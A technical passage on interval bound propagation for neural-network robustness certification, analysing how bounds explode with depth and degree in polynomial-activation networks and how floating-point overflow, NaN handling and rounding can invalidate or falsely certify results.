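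The factor of 64 is attainable. If all seven coefficients equal 1, the activation is the constant function 1, yet the computed interval is [0, 64]. If the coefficients alternate between 1 and −1, the activation is (1 − 2t)⁶, whose true range is [0, 1], but the computed interval is [−32, 32]. At degree 25, the highest in the later networks from Shoukry's group, the factor can reach about 33.6 million for a single activation.

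The Bernstein form can give wider bounds than the power form when it is evaluated operation by operation. The cubic f has Bernstein coefficients 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 2 on [0, 1], and evaluating it this way gives [0, 7], compared with [0, 3] from the power form. On [0.6, 0.8] the Bernstein form gives [0.632, 1.856], again wider than the power form's [0.776, 1.552].

### Losses from the formula and from the width

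For the degree-6 activation with all coefficients equal to 1, most of the overestimate comes from bounding the individual terms. The middle basis function, 20t³(1 − t)³, has a computed upper limit of 20, but its true maximum is 20/64 = 0.3125. Replacing each of the seven upper limits with the true maximum reduces their sum from 64 to about 3.77. The remaining gap between 3.77 and 1 comes from treating the basis functions as independent, although they cannot all peak at the same input.

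Both losses come from the formula. Another way to evaluate σ is repeated interpolation, which starts from the coefficients and replaces neighbouring values a and b with (1 − t)a + tb until one value remains. Bounding the two products separately can double the result at every step, which again gives a factor of 2ⁿ after n steps. But Neumaier notes that monotonicity gives an optimal enclosure for this interpolation. With t in [0, 1], the result lies between the smallest lower limit and the largest upper limit of the two values. Using this rule at every step removes the factor 2ⁿ and gives a final interval from the smallest coefficient to the largest.

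If one keeps the operation-by-operation formula, the loss depends on the width of the input interval. Suppose that t varies over [p, q] inside [0, 1], and let w = q − p be the fraction of [l, u] that the interval covers. The largest value of tᵏ is qᵏ, and the largest value of (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. By the binomial theorem, the upper limits of the basis functions then add up to

(q + 1 − p)ⁿ = (1 + w)ⁿ.

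The factor is therefore at most (1 + w)ⁿ, which is close to 1 + nw for narrow intervals and rises to 2ⁿ when the interval fills [l, u].

A centred form avoids the exponential growth with degree. Khedr and Shoukry prove a limit of 2n max|c| on the derivative of a Bernstein activation, in order to show that training gradients stay manageable. Their formula holds as written when u − l = 1; for other intervals, one has to divide it by u − l. Since x moves at most w(u − l)/2 from the midpoint, σ changes by at most nw max|c|, which limits its magnitude to (1 + nw) max|c|. For degree 6 and max|c| = 1, the two worst-case limits are:

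| Share of [l, u] covered, w | Operation by operation, (1 + w)⁶ | Centred, 1 + 6w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 11.39 | 4 |
| 1 | 64 | 7 |

The true magnitude is at most 1 in every row. The centred limit also depends on bounding the derivative with Khedr and Shoukry's formula, because evaluating the derivative operation by operation would bring the exponential factor back.

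Splitting the interval reduces the loss without changing the formula. Cutting [l, u] into ten equal pieces, bounding σ on each, and taking the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound reduces the worst case from 64 to 1.77. For the cubic on [0, 1], ten pieces tighten the term-by-term result from [0, 3] to about [0.717, 2.1]. An activation has only one input, so ten pieces take about ten times as much computation as one. Splitting a network's input box takes far more computation, since dividing the range of each of 784 pixels into ten pieces would make 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

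One can also compute the exact range of a single activation by evaluating it at the endpoints and at every interior point where its derivative is zero. For a cubic, this only requires solving a quadratic equation, but at degree 6 it requires reliably locating the real roots of a fifth-degree polynomial for each neuron, because every neuron has its own coefficients.

The limit of 2ⁿ applies to one activation whose input interval stays inside [l, u]. For degree 6, this limit is a factor of 64, which is far too small to explain bounds of minus infinity, so most of the growth on MNIST must come from repeated layers and from intervals that extend beyond [l, u].

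## How the widening compounds with depth and degree

If each of the five activation layers in Khedr and Shoukry's degree-6 network widened its interval by the full factor of 64, the total widening would be about 10⁹. That would rule out any certificate, but it is far below the point where floating-point numbers overflow. The bounds can reach minus infinity because a polynomial widens a wide interval by a larger factor than a narrow one, so the widening in one layer increases the factor in the next.

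### A recursion for the radius

A simplified model, derived from the interval rules, gives the speed of this growth. Take a layer that applies an affine map without a bias and then the activation σ(y) = yⁿ. Suppose that every input to the layer lies in [−r, r], and that the absolute weights in each row of W add up to G. After the affine map, the radius is Gr. For odd n, the activation turns [−Gr, Gr] into an interval of radius (Gr)ⁿ. For even n, repeated multiplication gives the same radius and the even-power rule gives half of it, which changes only the constant. One layer therefore maps the radius r to

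r′ = a rⁿ, with a = Gⁿ.

Exactly one positive radius stays the same under this map. Setting r′ = r gives

r* = a^(−1/(n−1)).

Now measure every radius in units of this threshold, as s = r/r*. Then s′ = a(s r*)ⁿ/r* = sⁿ · a r*ⁿ⁻¹, and the last factor equals 1 by the definition of r*. So s′ = sⁿ, and after L layers

s_L = s₀^(nᴸ).

The exponent nᴸ is the total degree of the network. Each layer multiplies the logarithm of s by n, so a radius that starts below the threshold shrinks towards zero, and one that starts above it grows doubly exponentially with depth.

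Suppose the activations are squaring functions, r* = 1, and the starting radius is only 1% above the threshold, s₀ = 1.01. The radius is still 3.6 after seven layers, but it reaches about 26,600 after ten and 2.5 × 10³⁵ after thirteen. At the fourteenth layer, it exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. With s₀ = 0.99, the radius after ten layers is about 0.00003.

The table gives the layer at which the radius overflows, again with r* = 1. The first number is for 32-bit arithmetic and the second for 64-bit.

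| Start s₀ | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 14 / 17 | 9 / 11 | 6 / 7 |
| 2 | 7 / 10 | 5 / 7 | 3 / 4 |
| 10 | 6 / 9 | 4 / 6 | 3 / 4 |
| 100 | 5 / 8 | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 |

Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit floating-point numbers helps very little. It raises the largest number from about 2¹²⁸ to about 2¹⁰²⁴, which makes its logarithm eight times larger. Each layer multiplies the logarithm of the radius by the degree n, so the extra range lasts only log_n(8) more layers, which is 3 at degree 2, about 1.9 at degree 3 and about 1.2 at degree 6.

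The exponent nᴸ is also why deep polynomial networks can represent complicated functions with few layers. Albool and colleagues prove that the approximation error of Bernstein networks can fall exponentially with depth, at a rate governed by n⁻ᴸ, if the network can represent the best approximating polynomial. Reducing nᴸ to control the bounds therefore also reduces what the network can express.

### Affine layers and the threshold

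The threshold depends strongly on the row sum G. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, use the fact that a Gaussian weight with mean zero and standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of √(2/π) σ. With m inputs and weights of variance 1/m, the average row sum is

G = m · √(2/π) · 1/√m = √(2m/π).

For m = 512, this is about 18. For a 3 × 3 convolution over 32 channels, where each output has 288 inputs, it is about 13.5.

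When the weights have variance 1/m and the inputs are independent with typical size 1, the weighted sum also has typical size 1, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Interval radii never cancel, so the same layer makes them 18 times larger. A network's values can therefore stay moderate on every real image while its intervals grow at every layer.

With G = 18, the threshold for the radius entering a layer is about 0.003 at degree 2, 0.013 at degree 3 and 0.031 at degree 6. A perturbation budget of ε = 0.1 exceeds all three. But at ε = 0.01, the model predicts blow-up at degree 2 and not at degree 6, which is the opposite of what happened on MNIST.

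The model goes wrong here because a pure sixth power is almost flat around zero. Real activations usually have a slope there, and even a pure power has one when the interval's centre is away from zero. In the small squaring network from the beginning, for example, h₁ has centre 2 and radius 0.15, and squaring it gives a radius of 0.6. The factor of 4 is the slope of y² at y = 2. To account for this, one can add a linear term:

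r′ = b r + a rⁿ,

where b is the row sum times the activation's slope. If b is below 1, a threshold still exists, at ((1 − b)/a)^(1/(n−1)). If b is 1 or more, every positive radius grows. It grows by a roughly constant factor per layer at first, and doubly exponentially once a rⁿ⁻¹ exceeds b.

For σ(y) = y + y⁶ and G = 18, an input radius of 0.001 grows to 0.018, 0.33, about 40,000 and 1.4 × 10³⁵ over the first four layers and overflows 32-bit arithmetic in the fifth. An input radius of 0.1 overflows in the third layer, so making the perturbation a hundred times smaller delays the overflow by only two layers.

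Khedr and Shoukry prove a limit on the derivative of a Bernstein activation, but it applies only within the interval [l, u] on which the activation was defined, so it does not rule out such growth elsewhere.

### Intervals that leave the stored range

In a Bernstein network, operation-by-operation IBP can also blow up when the computed interval for an activation's input extends beyond [l, u], even if every true input stays within those bounds.

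As before, let t = (x − l)/(u − l), so that t runs from 0 to 1 on the stored range. Suppose the computed interval overshoots this range on both sides by R times its length, so t lies in [−R, 1 + R]. The basis functions C(n, k) tᵏ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ are no longer weights between 0 and 1. The magnitude of the activation is at most

max|c| · the sum over k of C(n, k) |t|ᵏ |1 − t|ⁿ⁻ᵏ = max|c| · (|t| + |1 − t|)ⁿ,

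by the binomial theorem. At t = 1 + R, the two terms in the bracket are 1 + R and R, which gives a limit of max|c| (1 + 2R)ⁿ. The polynomial with coefficients alternating between 1 and −1 reaches it, because it equals (1 − 2t)ⁿ.

Operation-by-operation IBP bounds t and 1 − t separately, and each can reach 1 + R. Its limit is therefore max|c| (2 + 2R)ⁿ. For degree 6 and max|c| = 1, the two limits are:

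| Overshoot R | Polynomial itself, (1 + 2R)⁶ | Operation by operation, (2 + 2R)⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 113 |
| 1 | 729 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 8.6 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁸ |
| 100 | 6.6 × 10¹³ | 6.8 × 10¹³ |

The two columns converge as R grows. Once an interval lies far outside the stored range, evaluating the activation more carefully may not help, because the polynomial can actually take such values there. The error is in the interval, which contains inputs that the network never produces. Careful evaluation still helps with some polynomials. For example, if all the coefficients equal 1, the activation is the constant 1, yet operation-by-operation IBP returns an upper limit of 4,096 at R = 1.

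Khedr and Shoukry compute [l, u] for each layer over the whole input domain, using the smallest and largest coefficients of the previous layer. Operation-by-operation IBP starts from a much smaller box, but it can overestimate the activations in earlier layers by so much that its interval at a later layer is wider than the [l, u] stored for the whole domain.

This feedback also leads to a recursion. Let w be the width of the computed interval as a fraction of the stored range. If pixels range over [0, 1] and each may move by ε in both directions, the first activation layer has w = 2ε, because the affine map multiplies both widths by the same row sums. Now assume that all coefficients have the same magnitude, that both signs occur, and that every neuron in a layer has the same w. As long as w is at most 1 and the interval lies inside [l, u], the upper limits of the basis functions add up to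 (1 + w)ⁿ and the lower limits to (1 − w)ⁿ. The next layer's fraction is then

w′ = ((1 + w)ⁿ − (1 − w)ⁿ)/2.

For small w this is close to nw. Once the interval covers the whole stored range, the lower limits are zero or negative, so w′ is at least (1 + w)ⁿ/2. The row sums drop out of the formula because the stored ranges also grow with them.

For degree 6, this gives the following widths, as multiples of the range for the whole domain. Values above 1,000 are lower estimates.

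| After activation layer | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.12 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.76 | 87 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 15 | 2.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 4 | 4.4 | 7.3 × 10⁶ | over 10⁶⁷ |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10⁴ | over 10⁴⁰ | beyond 64-bit range |

At ε = 0.001, the fraction grows about sixfold per layer for the first three layers. The interval first exceeds the stored range after the fourth activation, and the fifth activation widens it by a factor of nearly 3,000.

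Bern-IBP avoids this feedback. For boxes inside the input domain, its intervals always stay within the stored ranges.

Real values can also leave a fitted range and grow in later layers. Kern and colleagues describe how one out-of-range activation can set off a cascade in an encrypted network. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) reports that activation inputs were out of range three training steps before the weights became undefined. The same difficulty arises in the theoretical paper *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026), which approximates a network by replacing each activation with a Chebyshev polynomial on a limited interval. Contributions from outside the intervals can grow from layer to layer, which rules out a direct argument over all inputs. The proof covers networks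 with a constant number of layers, for which the degrees and interval lengths stay manageable.

### ReLU and multiplicative networks

IBP bounds also grow with depth in ReLU networks, but much more slowly. ReLU never widens an interval, so each layer multiplies the width by at most its largest row sum. Shi and colleagues calculate that ReLU halves the width on average in a network with random weights, so each layer multiplies the width by an average of (m/2) times the mean absolute weight. With m = 512 and variance 1/m, that is about 9 per layer. After ten layers, the width is about 3.6 billion times the original. Starting from a radius of 0.1, it takes 42 layers to overflow 32-bit numbers and 324 to overflow 64-bit numbers. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers therefore allows nearly eight times as many layers, compared with only one or two more layers in a degree-6 network.

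The difference comes from how the activations scale. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, while doubling the input of y⁶ multiplies its output by 64. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) uses ReLU's scaling property to explain why signal variance follows a linear rule from layer to layer in random networks. That result concerns signals, not interval bounds, but the same property also gives ReLU intervals a roughly constant growth factor.

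These interval widths don't separate overestimation from a real change in the output. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure the overestimation directly. They define "tightness" as the width of the smallest box that contains the true outputs, divided by the width of the IBP box. In a network of affine layers alone, the true output radius is |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε for an input box of radius ε, while IBP computes |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative terms can't cancel as they do in the true radius.

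For two such layers with random Gaussian weights and 500 hidden neurons, Mao and colleagues find an expected tightness of about 0.056, so IBP intervals are about 18 times too wide. They prove that tightness falls at least exponentially with depth in random linear networks, and they observe the same trend in experiments with ReLU networks. Training with PGD barely raises the tightness. For a four-layer convolutional ReLU network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they report a tightness of 0.001, so the intervals are about a thousand times too wide. Intervals that wide rule out most certificates, but in high-degree polynomial networks the factor is far larger, at 10²⁰ or more.

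Bounds for multiplicative polynomial networks also grow exponentially with depth. Each hidden unit multiplies w₁ᵀz by the factors 1 + w₂ᵀz through 1 + w_Nᵀz. If IBP puts every wₙᵀz in [−ρ, ρ], the product rule that Abad Rocamora and colleagues use bounds the unit's magnitude by ρ(1 + ρ)ᴺ⁻¹, so each additional step multiplies the bound by 1 + ρ. For an image with 784 pixels, weights of variance 1/784 and ε = 0.1, the average radius of wₙᵀz is about 2.2. With this radius as ρ and centres of zero, the bound is about 86,000 for N = 10 and overflows 32-bit floating-point numbers at N = 76.

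Some of this growth is overestimation, because all the factors depend on the same input. For example, if z is in [−0.5, 0.5], the product of 1 + z and 1 − z is 1 − z², which lies in [0.75, 1], but interval multiplication gives [0.25, 2.25]. With five such pairs, the true product is still at most 1, but the interval's upper limit is 1.5¹⁰, about 58.

The advantage over polynomial activations disappears when blocks feed into one another. A block of degree d raises the scale of its input to the power d, just as an activation does, so stacking blocks again gives doubly exponential growth:

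| Network | Effect of one more layer or block on a wide interval | Growth with depth |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Multiplies the width by a roughly constant factor | Exponential |
| Multiplicative, one block | Multiplies by one more affine factor | Exponential |
| Polynomial activations of degree n | Raises the width to the power n | Doubly exponential |
| Stacked multiplicative blocks of degree d | Raises the width to the power d | Doubly exponential |

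For the polynomial networks, the total degree explains the table, because bounds above the threshold grow roughly as a constant raised to that degree.

### Comparison with the MNIST bounds

The recursion explains why IBP's bounds in Khedr and Shoukry's experiment overflowed at degrees 5 and 6 but remained small at degree 2. With five activation layers and r* = 1, the starting radius has to be 16 times the threshold for the bounds to overflow 32-bit numbers at degree 2. That multiple falls to 1.44 at degree 3, 1.09 at degree 4, 1.03 at degree 5 and 1.012 at degree 6.

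But the pure power law predicts the size of the bounds poorly. It implies that the logarithm of the bound's magnitude is proportional to n⁵ if s₀ stays the same. At ε = 0.1, the median bound at degree 3 is about −2 × 10⁸, so the law predicts about −10³⁵ at degree 4, but the measured median is −1.9 × 10²⁰.

The dependence on ε fits the power law even less well. If all five layers followed the law, raising ε from 0.04 to 0.1 would multiply the bound by 2.5 to the power n⁵, or about 10⁹⁷ at degree 3. The median grew only about 16,000-fold, which is 2.5 to the power 10.6. At degree 4, the corresponding exponent is 22.5 instead of 1,024. At degree 5, when ε rises from 0.01 to 0.04, it is about 40 instead of 3,125.

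The version with a linear term offers an explanation, because each layer multiplies this exponent by about 1 while the linear term dominates and by about n once the highest power does. The measured exponents of 10.6, 22.5 and 40 are somewhat larger than 3², 4² and 5², which would fit a network where most of the explosive growth happens in the last two or three activation layers and the earlier ones widen the intervals by more ordinary factors. These exponents are only rough estimates, since Khedr and Shoukry probably trained a separate network for each ε.

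At ε = 0.001, where the bounds grow far more slowly with degree, the intervals probably stay narrow enough in most layers for the slope to dominate.

The overshoot recursion comes closer for degree 6, although it gives multiples of the stored range, while the measured bounds are differences between scores. At ε = 0.001 it gives about 13,000, and the measured median was −2,335. At ε = 0.01 it predicts an overflow in the fifth layer, but the median was −1.3 × 10²⁴ and only some images had infinite bounds. At ε = 0.1 it predicts an overflow in the fourth layer, and every measured bound was −∞. The recursion probably overestimates because it gives every coefficient the largest magnitude, while trained coefficients vary. It also assumes that auto_LiRPA evaluated the Bernstein formula term by term, which Khedr and Shoukry don't confirm.

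## How a failed bound shows itself, and how to trace its cause

The growth recursions treat bounds as real numbers, which can be arbitrarily large, but a computer stores them in a floating-point format with a largest finite value. That value is 65,504 in half precision (a 16-bit format), about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in 32-bit, and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ in 64-bit. When a result is too large for the format, the processor normally returns infinity with the appropriate sign, and the program continues without an error message.

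A lower limit of −∞ or an upper limit of +∞ is useless but sound. However, later operations can combine these infinities in ways that have no defined value. A program that mishandles the undefined values can certify a prediction without proving anything about it.

### From infinity to NaN

Under IEEE 754, the floating-point standard that nearly all processors follow, ∞ − ∞ and 0 × ∞ both give NaN ("not a number"). Almost every operation on a NaN gives another NaN.

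The affine rule produces a NaN for the interval [−∞, ∞], because calculating the centre (l + u)/2 adds −∞ and ∞. Matrix multiplication spreads the NaN to every neuron of a dense layer, including those that give this input a weight of zero. An interval with only one infinite limit also produces a NaN. For example, [0, ∞] has centre ∞ and radius ∞, so with a weight of 1 the new lower limit is calculated as ∞ − ∞, although 0 would be valid.

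Some programs instead split W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻ and compute the lower limit as W⁺l + W⁻u. That doesn't help, because W⁺ is zero wherever W is negative, and 0 × ∞ is NaN.

The radius can also overflow before the limits do. The limits −3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10³⁸ both fit in 32-bit floats, but their difference doesn't. The centre is then 0 and the radius is infinite, so the next layer returns [−∞, ∞] without any NaN, unless one of the weights is zero. Halving the limits before subtracting them avoids this overflow.

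The product rule produces NaN when it multiplies a zero endpoint by an infinite one. For [0, 1] · [−∞, ∞], the four endpoint products are NaN, NaN, −∞ and ∞. Zero endpoints are common in Bernstein activations, where tᵏ has the interval [0, 1] whenever t covers the whole stored range.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) cites a report that MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on integer optimization, gave NaN results on pruned networks. Pruning sets weights to zero, so the NaNs may come from 0 × ∞, but the paper doesn't identify a cause.

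Khedr and Shoukry's tables of IBP bounds on MNIST contain many infinities and no NaN. An average is normally NaN if any of its values is NaN. With either affine rule, minus infinity could therefore appear on every image only if the overflow always happened in the last layer. That seems unlikely at degree 6 and ε = 0.1, so their program probably replaced or avoided NaNs, but they don't describe this step.

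### Tests that certify a NaN

Every ordered comparison with NaN is false. Khedr and Shoukry's pseudocode certifies a property if its lower bound is greater than 0 and returns "unknown" otherwise. A NaN bound fails this test, so the pseudocode returns "unknown," which is safe.

The tests "bound > 0" and "not (bound ≤ 0)" give the same result for ordinary numbers but not for NaN. If the bound is NaN, "bound ≤ 0" is false, so the second test certifies the prediction.

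The same mistake can be harder to spot when a program counts certified images by subtracting those with a bound of at most 0 from the total. Each image with a NaN bound then counts as certified. In branch-and-bound, a program that keeps only the boxes whose lower bound is at most some threshold silently drops every box with a NaN bound, and may then report that it has searched the whole input region when it hasn't.

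Minimum and maximum functions also differ in how they treat NaN:

| Function | Minimum of (NaN, 1) | Minimum of (1, NaN) |
|---|---|---|
| `minimum` in NumPy and PyTorch | NaN | NaN |
| `fmin` in C, NumPy and PyTorch | 1 | 1 |
| Built-in `min` in Python, `std::min` in C++ | NaN | 1 |

The 2019 version of IEEE 754 defines both of the first two behaviours, under the names minimum and minimumNumber.

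Ignoring NaN is dangerous when computing the margin. If the certified differences between the correct class and three others are 3.1, NaN and 2.4, `fmin` returns 2.4. Python's built-in `min` does too when the values are in this order. The program then certifies the image, although it has proved nothing about the class with the NaN.

Ignoring NaN in the product rule is usually harmless. If both intervals are valid and one has a zero endpoint, the remaining products still give the right limits in every case except [0, 0] · [−∞, ∞], where all four products are NaN. This holds only if the NaNs come from 0 × ∞ in that multiplication, not from an input that already contained NaN.

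Functions that remove NaNs and infinities from a tensor can make a failed bound worse. By default, PyTorch's `nan_to_num` replaces NaN with 0 and −∞ with the most negative finite number, and neither is generally a valid lower limit. A sound repair replaces the whole affected interval with [−∞, ∞] and records the change.

### Ranges of zero length

A Bernstein activation computes t = (x − l)/(u − l), which is undefined if its stored range [l, u] has zero length. This happens when all of a neuron's incoming weights are zero, or when every neuron feeding it is constant. Rounding can also collapse a short range to a point, since neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart. The division then gives NaN if x = l and infinity otherwise.

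The network itself performs this division, so it also fails on ordinary inputs. A common fix is to set a minimum length for the range. The network and the certifier need the same fix, because otherwise the certifier bounds a different function from the one the network computes.

The certifier can also divide by zero where the network doesn't. Khedr and Shoukry obtain the Bernstein coefficients for a smaller interval by cutting the stored range twice. If the first cut removes everything below the smaller interval's lower limit, the second divides by the distance from that limit to u, the upper end of the stored range. This distance is zero when the smaller interval is the single point u, and the published pseudocode doesn't check for it.

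### Outward rounding

Even a finite bound can be wrong, because floating-point arithmetic rounds nearly every result. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* describes as rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. An interval program that rounds to the nearest number returns [0, 0], which excludes the true value. With outward rounding, the first sum lies in [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2] and the result is [0, 2], which contains it.

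Outward rounding can also prevent a false certification when a limit overflows. Suppose the true limits are 10³⁹ and 10⁴⁰. Rounding to nearest in 32 bits gives [∞, ∞], whose lower limit is too high. If the next layer multiplies by 10⁻¹⁰, the lower limit should be 10²⁹, but the computed one is still infinite, so the program would certify the prediction whatever finite upper limits the other classes had. Rounding outward gives [3.4 × 10³⁸, ∞], whose lower limit is valid.

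Rounding errors matter when large terms cancel and leave a small positive margin, but they hardly matter for a bound of −10²⁰, which certifies nothing anyway. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding a value near 10⁸ can introduce an error of up to 4, which is comparable to the mean margins of about 7 that Bern-IBP proved on MNIST at ε = 0.001.

Jia and Rinard showed that rounding can invalidate published verification methods on ordinary trained networks. They took 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 that MIPVerify had proved robust. They darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded, used the verifier to find the nearby image closest to being misclassified, and added tiny random changes to it. They repeated this with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of these, they found a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out. The Winograd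 algorithm, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Looser methods have some protection against false certificates. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false certificates for the darkened images. But Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN's certificate was false under all five implementations. They also reject verifying a slightly larger ε as a safety margin, because the size of the error depends on the network.

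### The network that actually runs

Outward rounding gives an interval that contains the output the network would have in exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that this interval can miss the deployed network's output, because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition.

One example adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it again. In 64-bit arithmetic this order gives exactly 512, and interval arithmetic in the same order gives [512, 512]. If the computer instead starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones individually, each addition rounds back to 2⁵³, so subtracting 2⁵³ at the end gives 0.

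Szász and colleagues used such sums as triggers for backdoors, which switch a network to different behaviour. On a GPU with PyTorch, one network was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed them in batches of ten. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed both the hardest order-based backdoor and a backdoor that depended on the number format.

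A wider allowance for rounding would cover any order of addition. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a standard error bound of this kind for a sum of n products. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny term for results near zero. For 512 products, that is about 0.003% of that sum. In the example with 2⁵³, the corresponding 64-bit allowance is about 1,028, so an interval around 512 would also contain 0. The bound doesn't cover Winograd convolutions, which don't compute the sum of products directly.

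Murray's certifier uses this error bound for ReLU networks. Because the bound holds only for finite results, the certifier first checks each layer for possible overflow. It bounds both the largest single product and the sum of absolute products over all allowed inputs. The theory requires activations that introduce no rounding, such as ReLU, so it doesn't directly apply to polynomials.

Murray searched ordinary 8-bit images for false certificates on three naturally trained networks and found none at the usual perturbation sizes. Murray then added biases of a million to the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled them in the output layer. Test accuracy barely changed, but 24 of 9,549 certificates from a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic were now false. A polynomial in power form can produce large cancelling terms even if nobody adds them deliberately, so a normal output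 does not guarantee that rounding errors are small.

Accounting for rounding can make a bound useless. Murray reports that GPUPoly, an existing verifier that accounts for floating-point errors, certified almost nothing on four of five networks in 32-bit arithmetic.

Checking the network's program code directly isn't a practical alternative yet. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports the verdicts of eight software verifiers on 912 tasks. Without added models of the mathematical library, CBMC was right on 371, wrong on 121 and inconclusive on 420. ESBMC made no errors in that setting but decided only 162.

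### The IEEE 1788 interval standard

IEEE 1788, the 2015 standard for interval arithmetic, settles several of these cases. It defines an interval as a set of real numbers, so infinity can be an endpoint but not a member, and [∞, ∞] is not a valid interval. Because zero times any real number is zero, [0, 0] · [−∞, ∞] = [0, 0]. An ordinary IBP program can get the same result by treating 0 × ∞ as 0 when it multiplies endpoints. A zero weight then turns an infinite interval into [0, 0] instead of NaN.

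The standard also defines "decorations," labels that travel with an interval and record what happened during its computation:

- **com**: the function was defined and continuous on a bounded input, and the computed result is bounded.
- **dac**: the function was defined and continuous, but boundedness is no longer guaranteed.
- **def**: the function was defined, but perhaps not continuous.
- **trv**: there is no guarantee.
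- **ill**: the interval was invalid from the start.

Each result takes the weakest label among those of its inputs and the current operation. If an interval overflows, its label drops from com to dac and never returns to com, even if a later multiplication by zero makes the interval bounded again. Overflow alone leads to dac because polynomials are defined and continuous everywhere. Division by a range containing zero leads to trv, so the final label can distinguish overflow from such a division.

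In IEEE 1788 interval arithmetic, dividing by [0, 0] gives the empty set, whose lower bound is defined as +∞. The empty set therefore passes the test "lower bound > 0", so a certifier that uses an IEEE 1788 library also has to check for empty intervals.

### Finding the first layer that fails

Tracing a failure starts with choosing one network, one image and one ε for which the bound is infinite, undefined or enormous. The next step is to run the unperturbed image through the network and check that the weights, coefficients and outputs are finite.

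The next step is to compute the bounds again and test every limit for non-finite values after each layer. The details to record are the first layer where such a value appears, how many neurons are affected, whether the values are −∞, +∞ or NaN, and the largest finite magnitude in the previous layer. If that magnitude was around 10³⁰, overflow is the obvious explanation. If it was around 50, a zero-length range is more likely. When the failing layer is an activation, the same test can be applied after each power, product and sum inside it.

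Checking only the final output can miss a failure, because a later operation that ignores NaN can return a finite value. For example, `fmax(NaN, 0)` returns 0, so a ReLU written with `fmax` would hide the failure.

### Plotting the widths

A useful plot shows the logarithm of the interval width at the same point in each layer before the failure. It should include both the median and the maximum over the neurons, since one neuron is enough to cause an overflow.

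If every layer multiplies the width by a similar factor, the logarithm rises by a constant amount. Affine layers with ReLU typically behave like this. If polynomial activations dominate, each rise is about n times the previous one. The example σ(y) = y + y⁶ with a row sum of 18 shows the change from one pattern to the other:

| After layer | Radius | Logarithm (base 10) | Rise | Rise divided by previous rise |
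|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.001 | −3.00 | | |
| 1 | 0.018 | −1.74 | 1.26 | |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.49 | 1.26 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 4.60 | 5.09 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 × 10³⁵ | 35.16 | 30.55 | 6.0 |
| 5 (64-bit) | 3 × 10²¹⁸ | 218.47 | 183.32 | 6.0 |

The last column jumps at the third layer, where the sixth-power term overtakes the linear term. The ratio of the increases in the logarithms is more reliable than the ratio of the logarithms themselves, which changes with the unit of measurement.

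Plotting the final width against ε gives weaker evidence. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, measured output widths for six ReLU networks. With plain interval arithmetic, increasing the input size fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.1, increased the widths by factors of 4.6 to 9. But with affine forms, which track linear dependence, the same increase raised the width for one six-layer network from 0.19 to 131.77, a factor of almost 700. So the width can grow steeply with ε even in a network without polynomial activations.

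### Comparing the bounds with values the network reaches

Evaluating the network at many points in the input box, and recording the smallest and largest value of each neuron, helps show whether the network's real values are growing too. Each neuron's true range must contain this sampled range, so dividing the IBP width by the sampled width gives an upper limit on the overestimation factor.

Random points are a poor choice for images because they rarely bring a neuron close to its limits. If a first-layer neuron has 784 weights of equal size, its exact radius is √(3 × 784), or about 48, times the standard deviation of its values at uniformly random points. Even among 10,000 random points, the most extreme value will typically lie only about 4 standard deviations from the centre, or 8% of the way to the limit. The signs of a first-layer neuron's weights give the extreme corner directly. For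 later layers, a gradient-based attack can search for inputs that make the chosen neuron's value as large or as small as possible.

For the small squaring network at ε = 0.05, evaluating the four corners of the box is enough to suggest that the negative IBP bound is merely loose. If an attack finds a value outside the computed limits, the bound is wrong. If the violation is no larger than a plausible rounding error, missing outward rounding may explain it. A larger violation indicates a bug in the code.

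The attack needs its own check for NaN. If its gradients overflow, the modified image can become NaN, and every test of whether another class has a higher score then returns false. The program would record a failed attack and make the network look robust.

### Recomputing in 64 bits

The next step is to convert the weights, stored ranges and inputs to 64-bit numbers and repeat the calculation. Every 32-bit number has an exact 64-bit equivalent, so the conversion doesn't change the parameters.

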